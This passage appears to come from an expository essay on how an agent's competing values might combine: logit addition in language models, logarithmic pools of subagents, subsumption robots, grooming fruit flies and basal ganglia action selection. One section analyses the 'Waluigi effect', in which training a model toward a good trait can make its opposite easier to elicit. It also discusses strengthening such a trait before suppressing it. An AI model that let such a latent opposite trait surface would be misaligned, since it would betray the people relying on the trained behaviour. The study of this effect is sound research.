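D = −2 × log(sum over actions of √(P₁(a) × P₂(a)))

An integral replaces the sum when actions are continuous. D is zero for identical policies, about 1.1 for appetite and health, and infinite for policies with no action in common. The error is at most the discounted total of these divergences along the future that makes the total largest. A second result limits how much worse the composed policy can perform than the best policy for the combined task. This limit depends on the states the composed policy visits, so composition is nearly optimal when the two policies broadly agree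 in those states and in the states that could follow.

The divergence between two deterministic policies is infinite wherever they disagree, so the theory gives no guarantee about combining them. The researchers think their bound is probably loose, and a deterministic method did combine policies reasonably well in their simulated task of pushing a cylinder. Still, it makes sense that a value that supports many ways of getting what it favours is easier to combine with others than one that supports only one way.

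They also tested a real robot arm, which had learned one policy for stacking Lego blocks and another for avoiding an obstacle while moving towards the target block. With the obstacle in place, they ran each policy ten times. The avoidance policy never stacked the blocks. The stacking policy hit the obstacle every time and succeeded in 30 per cent of trials. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks every time.

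### An exact answer for either-or goals

*Compositionality of optimal control laws* (Todorov, 2009) shows that composition can be exact under stricter conditions. In the problems it considers, the world has passive dynamics, which determine how the state changes if the agent does nothing. The agent can choose any probabilities for the next state that the passive dynamics allow, but it incurs a cost equal to the KL divergence from its choice to the passive dynamics. It also incurs a cost in each state it passes through and a final cost when it stops.

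Let v(x) be the lowest total cost that the agent can expect from state x onwards, and define the state's desirability as z(x) = exp(−v(x)). If q(x) is the cost of being in the state, then

exp(q(x)) × z(x) = average of z over the next states under the passive dynamics

This equation is linear in z, so adding solutions gives another solution. Take several problems that share the same dynamics and running costs and differ only in their final costs f₁, f₂ and so on. A new problem whose final cost is

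f = −log(w₁ × exp(−f₁) + w₂ × exp(−f₂) + …)

has a desirability of w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … in every state. The best policy for the new problem follows directly, with no further planning.

That policy is a mixture in which policy k has a weight proportional to wₖzₖ(x). These weights are context gates derived from the mathematics, and they give a component more influence in states from which its own goal is easy to reach. A random dictatorship can therefore be optimal, provided that each component's probability of becoming dictator depends on the state.

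However, the goals combine as alternatives, so meeting the easier one is enough. With weights of 1 and final costs of 1 and 5, for example, the combined final cost is about 0.98. In a simulated reaching task, Todorov combined controllers for two targets. The hand went to one target or the other depending on where it started, and it could switch targets if something knocked it off course. This suits a thirsty animal between two streams. An animal that needs both food and safety has to combine its goals with "and", as the Lego robot did, and the combination is then no longer exact in general.

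### Adding logits in language models

Language models give the simplest practical examples, because they already work with logits, one for each token (a word or part of a word). *DExperts* (2021) combines three models to steer text towards a desired quality and away from an undesired one, such as toxicity:

logits = base + α × (expert − anti-expert)

The expert models text with the desired quality, the anti-expert models text with the undesired one, and α sets how strongly they count. Suppose the base model gives an insult a logit of 2 and a polite word a logit of 1. The expert gives the insult 0 and the polite word 2, while the anti-expert gives the insult 3 and the polite word 1. With α at 1, the totals are −1 for the insult and 2 for the polite word. If these are the only options, the chance of the insult falls from 73 to 5 per cent.

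*A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias in LLMs* (2025) uses the same formula with different models and shows that the result is proportional to the base probability times (expert ÷ anti-expert) to the power α. The anti-expert has a negative exponent, like a value with a negative gate. The exponents 1, α and −α sum to one, but because one of them is negative, this isn't a logarithmic pool and the guarantee for non-negative weights doesn't apply. Division can also do the opposite of a veto and strongly boost a token that is rare under both the expert and the anti-expert. With α = 1, a token with a probability of one in a thousand under the expert and one in a million under the anti-expert has its base score multiplied by 1,000.

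Later methods vary the weights or the starting point. *DLLG* (2026) trains a separate network to set every expert's weight at each token, based on the experts' internal states. The weights need not sum to one, so this is an additive-logit model with learned context gates. *PoEM* (2026) starts with a reference model's log-probabilities and adds weighted differences between them and those of policies already trained with reinforcement learning. It combines the models one token at a time. The paper treats this as an approximation to multiplying their probabilities for whole responses, because the two generally differ, as they did with the cafés.

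*Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) describes an easy case in which each expert differs from the base model only on its own separate set of outputs. The combination then reproduces every expert exactly on its set. For linear models, adding the changes to the models' weights has the same effect as adding the changes to their outputs. But this case assumes that no two experts change the same output, which excludes the conflicts that a theory of competing values most needs to explain.

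In practice, errors can do more damage in a product than in a mixture. In the experiments in *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models*, simple baseline methods worked well overall in mixtures but failed catastrophically in some products. The veto is a likely reason, since one probability that is far too low can ruin a product but has a limited effect on a mixture.

### Can every value gain from pooling?

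Whichever rule an agent uses, each of its values might do better or worse than it would alone. Lee, Kondor and Ngo study this mathematically. They represent a subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes and define its welfare from an outcome as the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. They chose this measure because language models train by maximising the log-probability of text. The subagents act together through a logarithmic pool P, and subagent i benefits if its expected welfare is higher under the pool than under its own distribution:

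gainᵢ = sum of P(o) × log Pᵢ(o) − sum of Pᵢ(o) × log Pᵢ(o)

A softmax value's log-probability is its bid minus a constant, so its gain is the change in its average bid. Appetite gets an average bid of 2.64 alone but 1.73 under the logarithmic pool, and health loses the same amount. No other rule could make both better off, because each would need an average bid above 2.64, and the two bids never total more than 4 for any action. Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove that such incompatible groups exist for any number of subagents. In their construction, each subagent strongly favours a different outcome, and no choice of positive weights makes them all better off.

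With only two possible outcomes, two different subagents can never both gain. If subagent i gives the first outcome a probability of xᵢ and the pool gives it x, then

gainᵢ = (x − xᵢ) × log(xᵢ ÷ (1 − xᵢ))

The pool's x always lies between x₁ and x₂. If the subagents give the first outcome probabilities of 60 and 90 per cent, an equally weighted pool gives it 79 per cent, so the first subagent gains and the second loses. If they favour opposite outcomes, both lose.

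A mixture can't benefit everyone either, however many outcomes there are. The proof uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. A mixture of different distributions has more entropy than its members have on average. This makes the weighted average of the members' gains negative, so at least one member loses.

With three or more outcomes, a logarithmic pool can benefit every subagent. Suppose a canteen serves soup, chips and salad. Alone, appetite would choose soup 89.9 per cent of the time, chips 10 per cent and salad 0.1 per cent, and health would swap the figures for chips and salad. An equal pool chooses soup 97.8 per cent of the time, and the expected welfare of each value rises from −0.33 to −0.20. Each value gives the other's second choice a very low probability, so multiplying the probabilities shifts the pool towards soup, their shared favourite. The general proof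 uses the same design, with one shared outcome and one private outcome for each subagent, and it works for any weights as long as no subagent has all the weight.

The gain is less impressive than it sounds, because much of it comes from making the subagents less random. Appetite likes soup best, so by this measure it would gain from choosing soup more often even without health. One of the paper's proofs relies on the fact that any subagent with a preference gains when the pool is just a sharper version of its own distribution.

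The impossibility results depend on two assumptions. The first is that the weights sum to one. If the subagents at 60 and 90 per cent use the plain product instead, the first outcome gets 93 per cent and both gain, even though there are only two outcomes. The second is that a subagent's welfare matches its own probabilities. Lee, Kondor and Ngo also consider subagents whose welfare is separate from what they tend to do. If one subagent nearly always produces A but prefers B, and the other does the reverse, an equal pool produces each half the time, and both gain. Measuring welfare by a subagent's own probabilities fits softmax values but wouldn't fit an agent with a habit it regrets.

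### Splitting an agent into subagents

Splitting a subagent into smaller ones doesn't change a logarithmic pool's policy if the parts pool to the original and their weights sum to its weight. For example, a modeller could replace appetite, which has a weight of a half, with a craving for sugar and a craving for fat, each with a weight of a quarter. The agent would behave the same as long as the two cravings pool to appetite. The logarithmic pool therefore avoids an arbitrary feature of the plain product, in which listing the same value twice doubles its influence.

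Welfare is less stable, because a subagent can gain from joining a group while one of its parts loses. In the proof, one part assigns almost zero probability to some outcome, and the other part is adjusted so that the pool still produces that outcome as often as before. The first part's expected welfare can therefore fall without limit. If all the subagents differ only slightly from the pool, they can't all be better off, so splitting a subagent into near-copies of itself doesn't create mutual gains. But if every member of a group strictly gains, any policy close enough to the group's own also comes from some group in which everyone gains.

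An agent's policy doesn't determine its subagents, which is the most important result for modelling values. Any distribution that gives every outcome some chance is the logarithmic pool of any number of distinct subagents, for almost any choice of weights. We can choose all but one of the subagents freely, then solve for the last. With two subagents of equal weight, the second is proportional to P² ÷ Q, where P is the agent's policy and Q is the first subagent.

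The agent that eats, halves and leaves the doughnut 27, 45 and 27 per cent of the time could therefore contain appetite and health, or equally a glutton with probabilities of 80, 10 and 10 per cent and a moderate with 3, 71 and 26. A modeller can even choose several of the subagents in advance and still find others to complete the set. The theorem concerns a single decision. Observing behaviour across situations can rule out some decompositions, but only if the modeller restricts how bids and gates may vary. The same ambiguity affects any search for values inside a neural network.

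### Luigi and Waluigi

Lee, Kondor and Ngo apply this theory to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to have a good trait can make the opposite trait easier to elicit. They call the subagent with the good trait Luigi and its opposite Waluigi, after Nintendo's hero and his spiteful rival. They prove that if Luigi's weight rises while the model's output barely changes, another subagent must compensate, and under certain conditions that subagent must be Waluigi.

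For example, consider a model that can be either polite or rude. Luigi bids 1 for being polite, Waluigi bids 1 for being rude, and a third subagent is indifferent. Their weights are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Raising Luigi's weight to 0.4 would make the model more polite unless Waluigi's weight also rose to 0.4, which would leave 0.2 for the indifferent subagent.

The general version measures how strongly each subagent's log-probabilities vary together with Luigi's under the current policy. When the weights change slightly, each outcome's log-probability shifts by approximately the sum, over all subagents, of the subagent's change in weight times its log-probability for that outcome, measured from its average. If Luigi's weight rises by δ and the output can move by at most ε, changes in the other subagents' weights must cancel any part of Luigi's extra push beyond ε. The theorem gives a minimum for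 how much weight Waluigi must gain to do this.

The theorem's result depends mostly on the condition that the output barely changes. People who train a model to be polite usually want its output to change, and if it changes enough, no other weight has to shift to compensate. Part of the paper's justification for the condition is that fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, often includes a penalty for moving far from the original. The theorem also assumes that subagents aligned with Luigi don't lose weight. Without that assumption, a second polite subagent could shrink instead, and Waluigi's weight could stay the same. The theorem also keeps the subagents fixed and changes only their weights, whereas real training might alter both.

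A further theorem compares two ways of making a bad outcome less likely when the policy can move only slightly. One strengthens Luigi alone, and the other first brings Waluigi out and then suppresses it. To a first approximation, the second achieves a strictly larger reduction. Roughly, training can push against bad outcomes more directly when Waluigi is already present. This is a theoretical result about small changes, and it would be risky to use it as a training recipe without testing whether a model's Waluigi can be reliably suppressed once strengthened.

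Lee, Kondor and Ngo caution that their subagents need not be interpretable or correspond to any identifiable circuit or persona in a trained model. "Luigi" and "Waluigi" are names for components of a probability model. Many sets of components can produce the same policy, so a model might have a Waluigi under one decomposition and none under another, even though its behaviour is the same.

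## What happens if one value can switch another off?

Adding bids or multiplying probabilities usually leaves every active value with some influence. Subsumption instead ranks the values in a fixed order, and only one controls the agent at a time, however strongly the values ranked below it bid.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks introduced the design in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986). Robot builders at the time usually divided a control system into a chain of stages, such as sensing, mapping, planning and moving, so the robot could do nothing until every stage worked. Brooks instead divided the system by behaviour, into eight levels of competence. At level 0 the robot avoids contact with objects, at level 1 it also wanders, and at level 2 it explores by heading for distant places that look reachable. At level 7 it would reason about how objects behave and change its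 plans accordingly. The builder debugs one layer, never alters it again, and adds the next on top. If a higher layer fails or takes too long, the layers below still produce sensible behaviour.

### A robot that walks around people

Brooks built each layer from small modules called finite state machines, simple programs that are always in one of a few states and change state when a message arrives or time runs out. The modules share no memory and send messages along connections called wires. They often lose messages because a new message overwrites an unread one.

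A higher layer can interfere with a lower one in two ways. In suppression, it replaces the usual messages to a lower module's input with its own. In inhibition, it blocks a lower module's output without replacing it. The effect of each interfering message lasts for a set time. If the layers represent values, one value can take over from another by suppression or veto it by inhibition. Either way, the lower layer keeps running and gets no information about what has happened to its messages.

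Suppose the robot is crossing a machine room towards the far end when somebody steps in front of it. With only the bottom layer, the robot would treat the person as a repulsive force, and a module called Runaway would turn it away. The wander layer picks a random heading about every ten seconds, but the explore layer has chosen the far end of the room as its goal, so its headings suppress the random ones. A module in the wander layer called Avoid bends the explore layer's heading away from the person and sends the result to the module that turns the robot. This suppresses Runaway's command to retreat, so the robot goes around the person and continues towards the far end.

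Runaway issues commands throughout. Another module in the bottom layer can still halt the robot if something appears directly ahead, because the higher layers don't interfere with its wire. When the robot gets close to its goal, the explore layer stops sending headings and wandering resumes. If the robot then sits idle for a few seconds, the explore layer inhibits wandering, which keeps the robot in place while it looks for another destination.

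The detour comes from adding two forces, not from one value switching another off. The avoid module treats the goal as an attractive force and adds it to the repulsion from obstacles, much as the additive model adds bids. It can also fail in the same way. When faulty sonar readings led the robot to choose a goal behind a wall, the two forces nearly cancelled and the robot stopped. The explore layer then detected that the robot was idle and chose a new goal. So Brooks's robot used override between some modules and addition inside at least one. *Critical Analysis of Programming in Societies of Behaviors* (Cudhea, 1986) describes a later proposal from the same group that allowed either a weighted average or a choice by priority, depending on what was being decided.

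### Health on top

The pure version of the rule is easy to write down. Let k be the highest layer whose trigger is on in context c. Then

P(a | c) = Pₖ(a | c)

where Pₖ is the policy that layer k would follow alone. Each layer is a value, and its trigger is a context gate with only two settings, open and shut. In Brooks's design a layer issues a command and doesn't rank the alternatives, so Pₖ gives one action a probability of 1.

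Suppose health is the top layer in the agent with the doughnut, and its trigger is having seen a doctor in the past week. For that week the agent always leaves the doughnut. Afterwards appetite takes over, and the agent always eats all of it. It never eats half, because neither layer issues that command.

Dominance is therefore absolute within a context. Skipping lunch can triple appetite's bids without changing the outcome, and five lower values together do no better than appetite alone. Ten identical doughnuts are no more tempting than one, so the model avoids the additive model's trouble with duplicate options. It also needs no exchange rate between values. Cudhea, who compared four early systems for combining behaviours, thought it "amazingly difficult" to find a common frame in which to compare their suggestions. A fixed order makes that comparison unnecessary. However, it violates one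 of the five conditions in Simpkins and Isbell's impossibility result, that no single module always gets its way, because health always gets its way when its trigger is on.

An additive model can come close to a fixed order by giving health a gate of 100, so that health decides every choice among the three doughnut options. The two models still differ when health rates the options equally. Suppose the choice is between an apple and a pear, and appetite favors the pear. If the bids are added, appetite breaks the tie. If health has taken over the output, it picks a fruit arbitrarily and appetite's preference has no effect. A health layer that only inhibited doughnuts would leave the choice of fruit to appetite, which is a good reason to prefer a veto to a takeover when a value's only role is to rule something out.

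In the additive model, the agent passed through a compromise as control shifted between values, but under subsumption it goes straight from one extreme to the other when the trigger changes. If the trigger stays near its threshold, the agent could keep switching back and forth. For example, if fear takes over a deer's behaviour above a certain strength of wolf scent, a gusty wind might make the deer alternate between starting to drink and starting to bolt. Brooks's time limits would help, because one whiff would keep fear in control for a while after the scent had faded.

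### What brain damage reveals in rats

An overruled value may not show in the agent's behavior. If health's trigger were always on, the agent would behave exactly like one with no appetite. But appetite would still be running, so disabling the health layer should immediately restore appetite's effect on behavior.

Brain damage provides a test of this kind. *Layered Control Architectures in Robots and Vertebrates* (Prescott, Redgrave and Gurney, 1999) compares Brooks's design with research on vertebrate brains. A cat or rat without its cerebral cortex still searches for food, eats enough to maintain its weight, and fights or escapes when attacked, though clumsily and often at the wrong moment. Without most of its forebrain, it can still stand, walk and groom, but it can no longer combine actions into a complete behaviour such as feeding. The neurologist John Hughlings Jackson proposed in 1884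 that higher centres inhibit lower ones, and that damage to a higher centre returns control to the next one down.

Prescott and colleagues think the rat's defences against harm are organised in this way. In simplified form, the layers are:

| Part of the nervous system | Trigger | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal cortex | A learned danger that has become harmless | Holding back the learned fear |
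| Amygdala | Something that once came before pain | Any of the defences below |
| Midbrain and hypothalamus | Signs of a predator | Freezing, fleeing or fighting |
| Hindbrain | A sudden sight or sound | Startle |
| Spinal cord | Painful contact | Pulling the limb away |

The best evidence for the top of this table comes from experiments on learned fear. Researchers paired a tone with an electric shock until the tone alone made animals react defensively. They then played the tone without the shock, and over several weeks the reactions faded away, as if the animals had forgotten. When the researchers then damaged a small part of the frontal cortex, the fear came back at full strength the next time the tone sounded.

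The fear had apparently been there all along, and the frontal cortex had learned to inhibit it. This matters for drift because the animals' behaviour changed for weeks while the value behind the old behaviour stayed the same. A change like this can reverse suddenly if the higher layer fails. So if a behaviour disappears, that isn't good evidence that the value behind it has gone.

However, the experiment doesn't show that the frontal cortex works as a switch. Removing the cortex would also bring the fear back if the cortex were adding a large bid against it. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by making the fear stronger while leaving the cortex intact. Strong enough fear should outbid an opposing bid, whereas a switch should block fear of any strength.

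Another part of the system works by degrees. When a rat is already afraid, its amygdala makes its startle at a loud noise much larger. The higher layer turns up the lower one's reaction without replacing it, so it is more like a context gate that scales bids than one that opens or shuts. As Prescott and colleagues point out, subsumption can imitate this if the higher layer supplies a number that sets the strength of the lower layer's response. However, this stretches the idea of one layer overriding another.

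Rats also show the abrupt reversals that the model predicts. A wild rat that sees a threat more than ten metres away usually freezes. At intermediate distances it runs, if it has an escape route. When the threat is less than half a metre away, the rat abruptly stops fleeing and makes defensive cries, and if the threat comes closer still, it leaps and bites. Prescott and colleagues mention a hypothesis that separate filters in the midbrain respond to different amounts and speeds of darkening on the retina, each wired to its own reaction. On that hypothesis, the filters are all in the same layer, so the reversals are evidence for sharp triggers but not for a higher layer overruling a lower one.

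### Dusty flies

Fruit flies allow a more direct test, because experimenters can turn on one behaviour while another is competing with it. A fly coated in dust can't clean its whole body at once, so its cleaning movements compete. In *A suppression hierarchy among competing motor programs drives sequential grooming in Drosophila* (2014), Seeds, Ravbar and colleagues found that the fly cleans its eyes first, then its antennae, abdomen, wings and thorax. They measured this order by photographing flies at intervals and counting the yellow dust left on each part.

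The researchers bred flies in which selected neurons contained a heat-sensitive channel. Warming a fly to 30°C activated those neurons and made it clean one part of its body, even when the fly had no dust on it. They then warmed the flies, coated them in dust, and left them to groom for 25 minutes. If earlier movements suppress later ones, a fly that can't stop cleaning its abdomen should still clean its head but never clean its wings.

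Flies whose abdomen cleaning was kept permanently active by heat cleaned their heads, moved on to their abdomens and stayed there. Flies with permanently active head cleaning left their rear parts dusty. Ordinary dust on the head was enough for head cleaning to override strong artificial activation of abdomen or wing cleaning, so head cleaning didn't win merely because heat had activated it artificially.

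Each movement might instead have triggered the next. To test this, Seeds and colleagues switched off the artificial activation by cooling the flies. Clean flies didn't go on to the next movement in the sequence, but dusty flies turned to the next part that was still dirty. For example, a fly with a clean head and abdomen mostly cleaned its wings.

Seeds and colleagues propose a less rigid explanation for this behavior than subsumption, which it resembles. In their simulation, dust activates all the cleaning movements at once, and a winner-take-all rule selects the most active. They could reproduce the usual order either by making some movements more sensitive to dust than others or by having earlier movements inhibit later ones but not the reverse. Without either difference, the simulated fly cleaned its parts in no particular order.

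For example, suppose eye cleaning is three times as sensitive to dust as wing cleaning. When both parts are fully coated, their activations are 3 and 1, so the fly cleans its eyes. Eye cleaning seems to have absolute priority at first because its activation starts so much higher. Once the eyes have lost two thirds of their dust, the activations are equal, and the fly then switches between the two. Real flies also keep going back to parts they have already cleaned. Comparing activations explains this without any extra assumption, while a strict switch would produce it only if new dust kept triggering eye cleaning.

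The flies also show that a high-priority value need not monopolise behaviour. Their legs pick up dust as they clean, and every so often they stop to rub their legs together. Seeds and colleagues reproduced this by putting leg rubbing near the top of the hierarchy. It takes over when the legs are dirty enough, but rubbing removes the dust that activated it, so the fly soon goes back to cleaning the rest of its body. Leaving a doughnut alone, however, doesn't remove what activated the health value. The doughnut and the memory of the doctor are still there, so appetite stays suppressed until the week is over.

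Later studies have kept the general model. A follow-up, *Simultaneous activation of parallel sensory pathways promotes a grooming sequence in Drosophila*, supports the idea that the sequence starts with all the senses signaling for cleaning at once. It also compares the flies to molluscs, which suppress mating while they feed. *A comprehensive mechanosensory connectome reveals a somatotopically organized neural circuit architecture*, which maps the wiring behind head grooming, uses the same model but describes the search for the full circuits as unfinished. Until someone finds them, it is hard to know how much of the grooming order comes from sensitivity to dust and how much from one-way inhibition.

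### When the order is wrong

The most serious objection to a fixed order is that a higher layer can't take into account how much is at stake for a lower one. Suppose the agent's blood sugar falls dangerously low in the week after its visit to the doctor, and a doughnut is the only food nearby. Appetite might bid 300 for eating it, but health's trigger is on, so the agent leaves the doughnut and faints. *A fine-grained alternative to the subsumption architecture for mobile robot control* (Rosenblatt and Payton, 1989) traces the design's basic limitations to this kind of isolation, in which information inside one behaviour is unavailable to the others.

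A designer can fix the fainting by adding a layer for low blood sugar above health, or by making health's trigger more specific. Either change is easy on its own, but ten triggers can be on or off in 1,024 combinations, and a single priority order has to give acceptable results in every combination that occurs. According to Prescott and colleagues, Brooks acknowledged that a good scheme becomes harder to design as layers are added, and explored extensions to the architecture that might help.

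In *On Three-Layer Architectures*, Gat (1998) quotes a 1991 critique by Hartley, a roboticist who had tried subsumption and found it not modular enough because higher layers interfered with the inner workings of lower ones. A small change to a low layer could therefore mean redesigning the whole controller. Hartley also found that it was sometimes "completely artificial" to call one behaviour higher than another, and that low layers sometimes ought to override high ones.

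Gat adds that nothing in the architecture enforces its layers. Its one basic operation lets a message on one wire override a message on another, and designers must impose any order themselves. A model of values has the same problem, because a model with one layer for each situation could reproduce any consistent behaviour. A fixed order is informative only when there are far fewer layers than situations and the triggers are simple.

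The most ambitious subsumption robot, Herbert, was supposed to fetch drink cans from around an office. Gat could find no record that it ever completed the task flawlessly, and no later robot of its kind had matched its abilities. Two other robots, Tooth and Rocky III, also had layers, but their higher layers gave the lower ones input or advice instead of overriding their results. Both could find small objects and bring them back, and they completed dozens of trials without failing. Gat admits that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because Herbert had the harder task and a more complicated vision system.

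These complaints are about engineering, and Gat notes that Hartley's critique doesn't address subsumption as a model of human intelligence. Evolution could still have produced a design that people find hard to extend, since it has had much longer to debug it. The objection about losses is harder to dismiss. An animal that always obeyed the same value in a given context, however much its other values lost, would often do badly, so we should expect brains to have some way of comparing strengths. Prescott and colleagues propose that vertebrates supplement their layers with a central selector in the basal ganglia. But *Cross Paradigm Analysis of Autonomous Agent Architecture* warns that a system that focuses its attention centrally may miss dangers that a bottom layer with its own sensors is well placed to catch.

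### Learning when to take over

In Brooks's original design, the wiring stays the same unless somebody changes it, so the model predicts no drift, which is plainly wrong for animals. In *Learning to Coordinate Behaviors*, Maes and Brooks (1990) relaxed this by letting each behaviour learn the conditions in which activating it makes positive feedback most likely and negative feedback least likely. They tested the algorithm on a six-legged robot, which learned to coordinate its legs and walk forward.

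Here learning changes only the triggers, not the behaviours. If this kind of learning were added to a fixed order, the dominant value could change over time even though the ranking stayed the same. For example, if health kept getting bad results when it took control in the week after a doctor's visit, learning might change its trigger so that it stayed inactive then. Health would still outrank appetite, but it would not affect what the agent ate that week. To predict such an agent's behaviour, a modeller would have to track its triggers as well as its priorities.

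Learned triggers can also fail to settle on good behaviour. In *Learning to Coordinate Behaviours on a Four-Legged Robot*, Taylor tried the algorithm on a simulated robot. A four-legged robot has less room for error because it can lift only one foot at a time without losing its balance. The simulated robot never learned to coordinate its legs well enough to stop falling over.

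## Does the brain choose actions by a competition of this kind?

An animal with a fixed order of priorities can't weigh a faint smell of wolf against desperate thirst. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The Basal Ganglia*, proposed that vertebrates have a central switch in the basal ganglia that compares candidate actions and releases the one with the most support. Researchers have since turned the proposal into a circuit model and used it to control robots, and one version of the circuit computes exactly the softmax of summed bids. But it is less certain that real basal ganglia choose between actions at all.

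### Many systems, one body

A deer's systems for drinking and escaping can be active at the same time, but both control the same legs. The conflict can be settled by having every system inhibit every other, so that the most active one suppresses the rest. With n systems, this takes n(n − 1) connections, because each system must connect to the other n − 1. A central switch takes only 2n, with one connection from each system to the switch and one back.

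With three systems, mutual inhibition and a switch each need six connections. With 20, mutual inhibition needs 380 and a switch needs 40. Adding a twenty-first system would take 40 more connections under mutual inhibition, many of them between distant parts of the brain, but only two with a switch.

A switch also separates choosing an action from performing it, so evolution can improve how an animal drinks without upsetting the balance between drinking and escaping. In a network of mutual inhibition, a change to one system might alter every contest.

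These are arguments about good design, which evolution doesn't always find. The anatomy is more direct evidence. The basal ganglia receive signals from almost the whole cortex and send output to areas that control movement. They seem to exist in every group of vertebrates, and their main input structure takes up a roughly similar share of the forebrain in each, even though the cortex has grown much larger in mammals. That would make sense if the same switch came to serve more systems. Redgrave and colleagues accept that selection happens elsewhere in the brain too, and suggest that mutual inhibition operates inside the basal ganglia, where the connections can be short.

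A central switch can compare drinking with fleeing only if both are measured on the same scale. The additive model needed such an exchange rate too, and here the common scale is salience, the urgency of each candidate action. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that one group of neurons could signal both the action, through its pattern of firing, and the action's salience, through its total amount of firing. Evolution and learning would set the exchange rate, but this account doesn't give a modeller its value.

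They also list three things that a good switch should do. An action with a slight lead should win quickly and completely. The losing actions shouldn't interfere with the winner's movements. And the current action should have some advantage over its rivals. Otherwise, an animal that was both hungry and thirsty would keep alternating between one sip and one bite, because each would leave the other need slightly stronger. A softmax that drew a new action every second would fail the first and third requirements, because it would keep switching between two actions with nearly equal scores.

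### Releasing the brake

The output neurons of the basal ganglia fire constantly, at around 60 spikes per second in primates, and inhibit the areas that produce movement. The basal ganglia therefore select an action by silencing the neurons that hold it back, which lets through a command that was already on its way to the muscles.

Kevin Gurney, Tony Prescott and Peter Redgrave worked out how the parts might do this in *A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia* (2001). The main parts are:

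| Part | Role in the model |
|---|---|
| Striatum | Receives the salience of each action and inhibits the output neurons for that action |
| Subthalamic nucleus | Also receives the saliences, and excites the output neurons for every action |
| External globus pallidus | Restrains the subthalamic nucleus |
| Output nuclei | Hold back every action whose neurons the striatum has not silenced |
| Dopamine neurons | Adjust how strongly the striatum responds to its input |

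Each candidate action has its own channel, which is a group of neurons in each of these parts. The striatum does not respond to channels with very low salience. For each of the others, it inhibits only the matching channel in the output nuclei. The subthalamic nucleus excites all the channels.

For example, suppose drinking has a salience of 5 and bolting has 3, the striatum passes on these amounts as inhibition, and the subthalamic nucleus sends 4 units of excitation to every channel. The output neurons for drinking receive a net input of −1, so the brake comes off. Those for bolting receive +1, and those for an action with no salience receive +4, so these brakes tighten. In the more detailed version that later controlled a robot, the input to channel i of the output nuclei is

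0.9 × total subthalamic activity − striatal activity in channel i − 0.3 × pallidal activity in channel i

Humphries and Gurney explain in *Making decisions in the dark basement of the brain* how the same wiring switches between actions. If a wolf appears and the salience of bolting jumps to 9, the subthalamic nucleus excites every output channel more strongly, which suppresses drinking again. At the same time, the striatum inhibits the output channel for bolting strongly enough to let the animal bolt.

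In this design, every new competitor adds to the excitation that all the channels receive, so with enough competitors none could win. The external globus pallidus prevents this by keeping the total excitation within bounds as competitors are added. The subthalamic nucleus excites it, and it inhibits the subthalamic nucleus in return.

A loop outside the basal ganglia makes the chosen action persist. When the basal ganglia stop inhibiting that action, part of the thalamus can excite the cortex, which increases the action's salience. A rival then has to exceed the action's original salience plus this increase.

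Dopamine makes striatal D1 neurons, which inhibit the output nuclei directly, respond more strongly to their input. It makes striatal D2 neurons, which act through the external globus pallidus and tend to tighten the brakes, respond less strongly. The model multiplies the input to D1 neurons by 1 + λ and the input to D2 neurons by 1 − λ, where λ is the dopamine level. More dopamine therefore makes all the brakes easier to release.

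### A robot with hunger and fear

A hungry rat in an unfamiliar box first keeps to the walls, then later fetches food from the middle and carries it to a corner to eat. In *A robot model of the basal ganglia*, Prescott, Montes González and colleagues (2006) gave a similar task to a wheeled robot six centimetres across. Small cylinders stood in for food, and lamps marked two corners as nests. The robot had five action systems, for looking for cylinders, picking them up, looking for walls, following walls and putting cylinders down. Its simulated fear faded with time spent in the arena, and its simulated hunger grew until it delivered a cylinder to a nest.

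The salience of each action was a weighted sum of hunger, fear and what the robot could sense. With a wall nearby, no cylinder in range and nothing in the gripper, the sums for two of the actions were roughly

look for a cylinder = 0.24 + 0.45 × hunger − 0.06 × fear

follow the wall = 0.23 + 0.21 × fear

In the terms used here, hunger and fear are values, the weights are their bids, and the current levels of hunger and fear are the gates. The robot therefore adds its values' bids, as in the additive model, and the basal ganglia circuit replaces the softmax. On these numbers, looking for a cylinder becomes more salient once hunger exceeds about 60 per cent of fear. (The following system could also raise its own salience for a while if the robot was losing track of the wall.)

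The circuit's output then controlled the robot's movements through a gating signal for each action:

gate = 1 − (output of the action's channel ÷ output when nothing is competing)

The signal stays between 0 and 1. The robot multiplied each system's motor commands by that system's gating signal and added up the results. A signal of 1 let the commands through at full strength, and 0.5 halved them. Prescott and colleagues counted an action as fully selected at 0.95 or above and as unselected below 0.05. Selection was clean if one action was fully selected and the rest were unselected, and distorted if another action was also partly selected. They measured the distortion as

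2 × (sum of all the gating signals − the winner's) ÷ sum of all the gating signals

If the winner has a signal of 1 and a single loser leaks through at 0.25, the distortion is 0.4.

Over five trials of five minutes each, 84.4 per cent of about 10,000 contests ended in clean selection. Another 9.7 per cent ended with an action only partly selected and 5.9 per cent with none, and no contest was distorted. The robot first avoided open space, then foraged, and sat idle when it was neither hungry nor afraid. In 10.1 per cent of time steps, the feedback loop kept it on an action after a rival action had become more salient.

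A more revealing test added 0.4 to the salience of every action. This would leave a softmax's probabilities unchanged, but the robot never completed a foraging trip in five trials. It approached a cylinder, backed away to make room for its gripper, lost sight of the cylinder and went off to look for one. Because the circuit is sensitive to the overall level of salience, it predicts that an animal with several urgent needs should behave less coherently than one with several mild needs, even if the differences in urgency between the needs are the same. The additive-logit model doesn't predict this.

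Girard, Cuzin and colleagues (2003), in *A basal ganglia inspired model of action selection*, compared the circuit with a plain winner-take-all rule in a Lego robot that had to take in energy on dark tiles and digest it on bright ones. The robot survived for more than an hour in every run under both rules. With the circuit, its typical meal lasted about 1.8 times as long, because it kept eating after its falling need for food had made eating less salient than another action. When the robot also had a competing urge to groom, it switched back and forth between eating and grooming under the winner-take-all rule, but with the circuit it could finish one before starting the other.

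Much of this advantage probably comes from persistence alone. The researchers acknowledge that a simple feedback loop would add persistence to a winner-take-all rule, but argue that the rule would then need something like the circuit's control pathway to prevent runaway feedback. They also tuned the weights by hand and used somewhat different weights for the two rules. Both robot studies show that the proposed circuit can select actions in the physical world, but they don't show that brains use it.

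### Too little dopamine and too much

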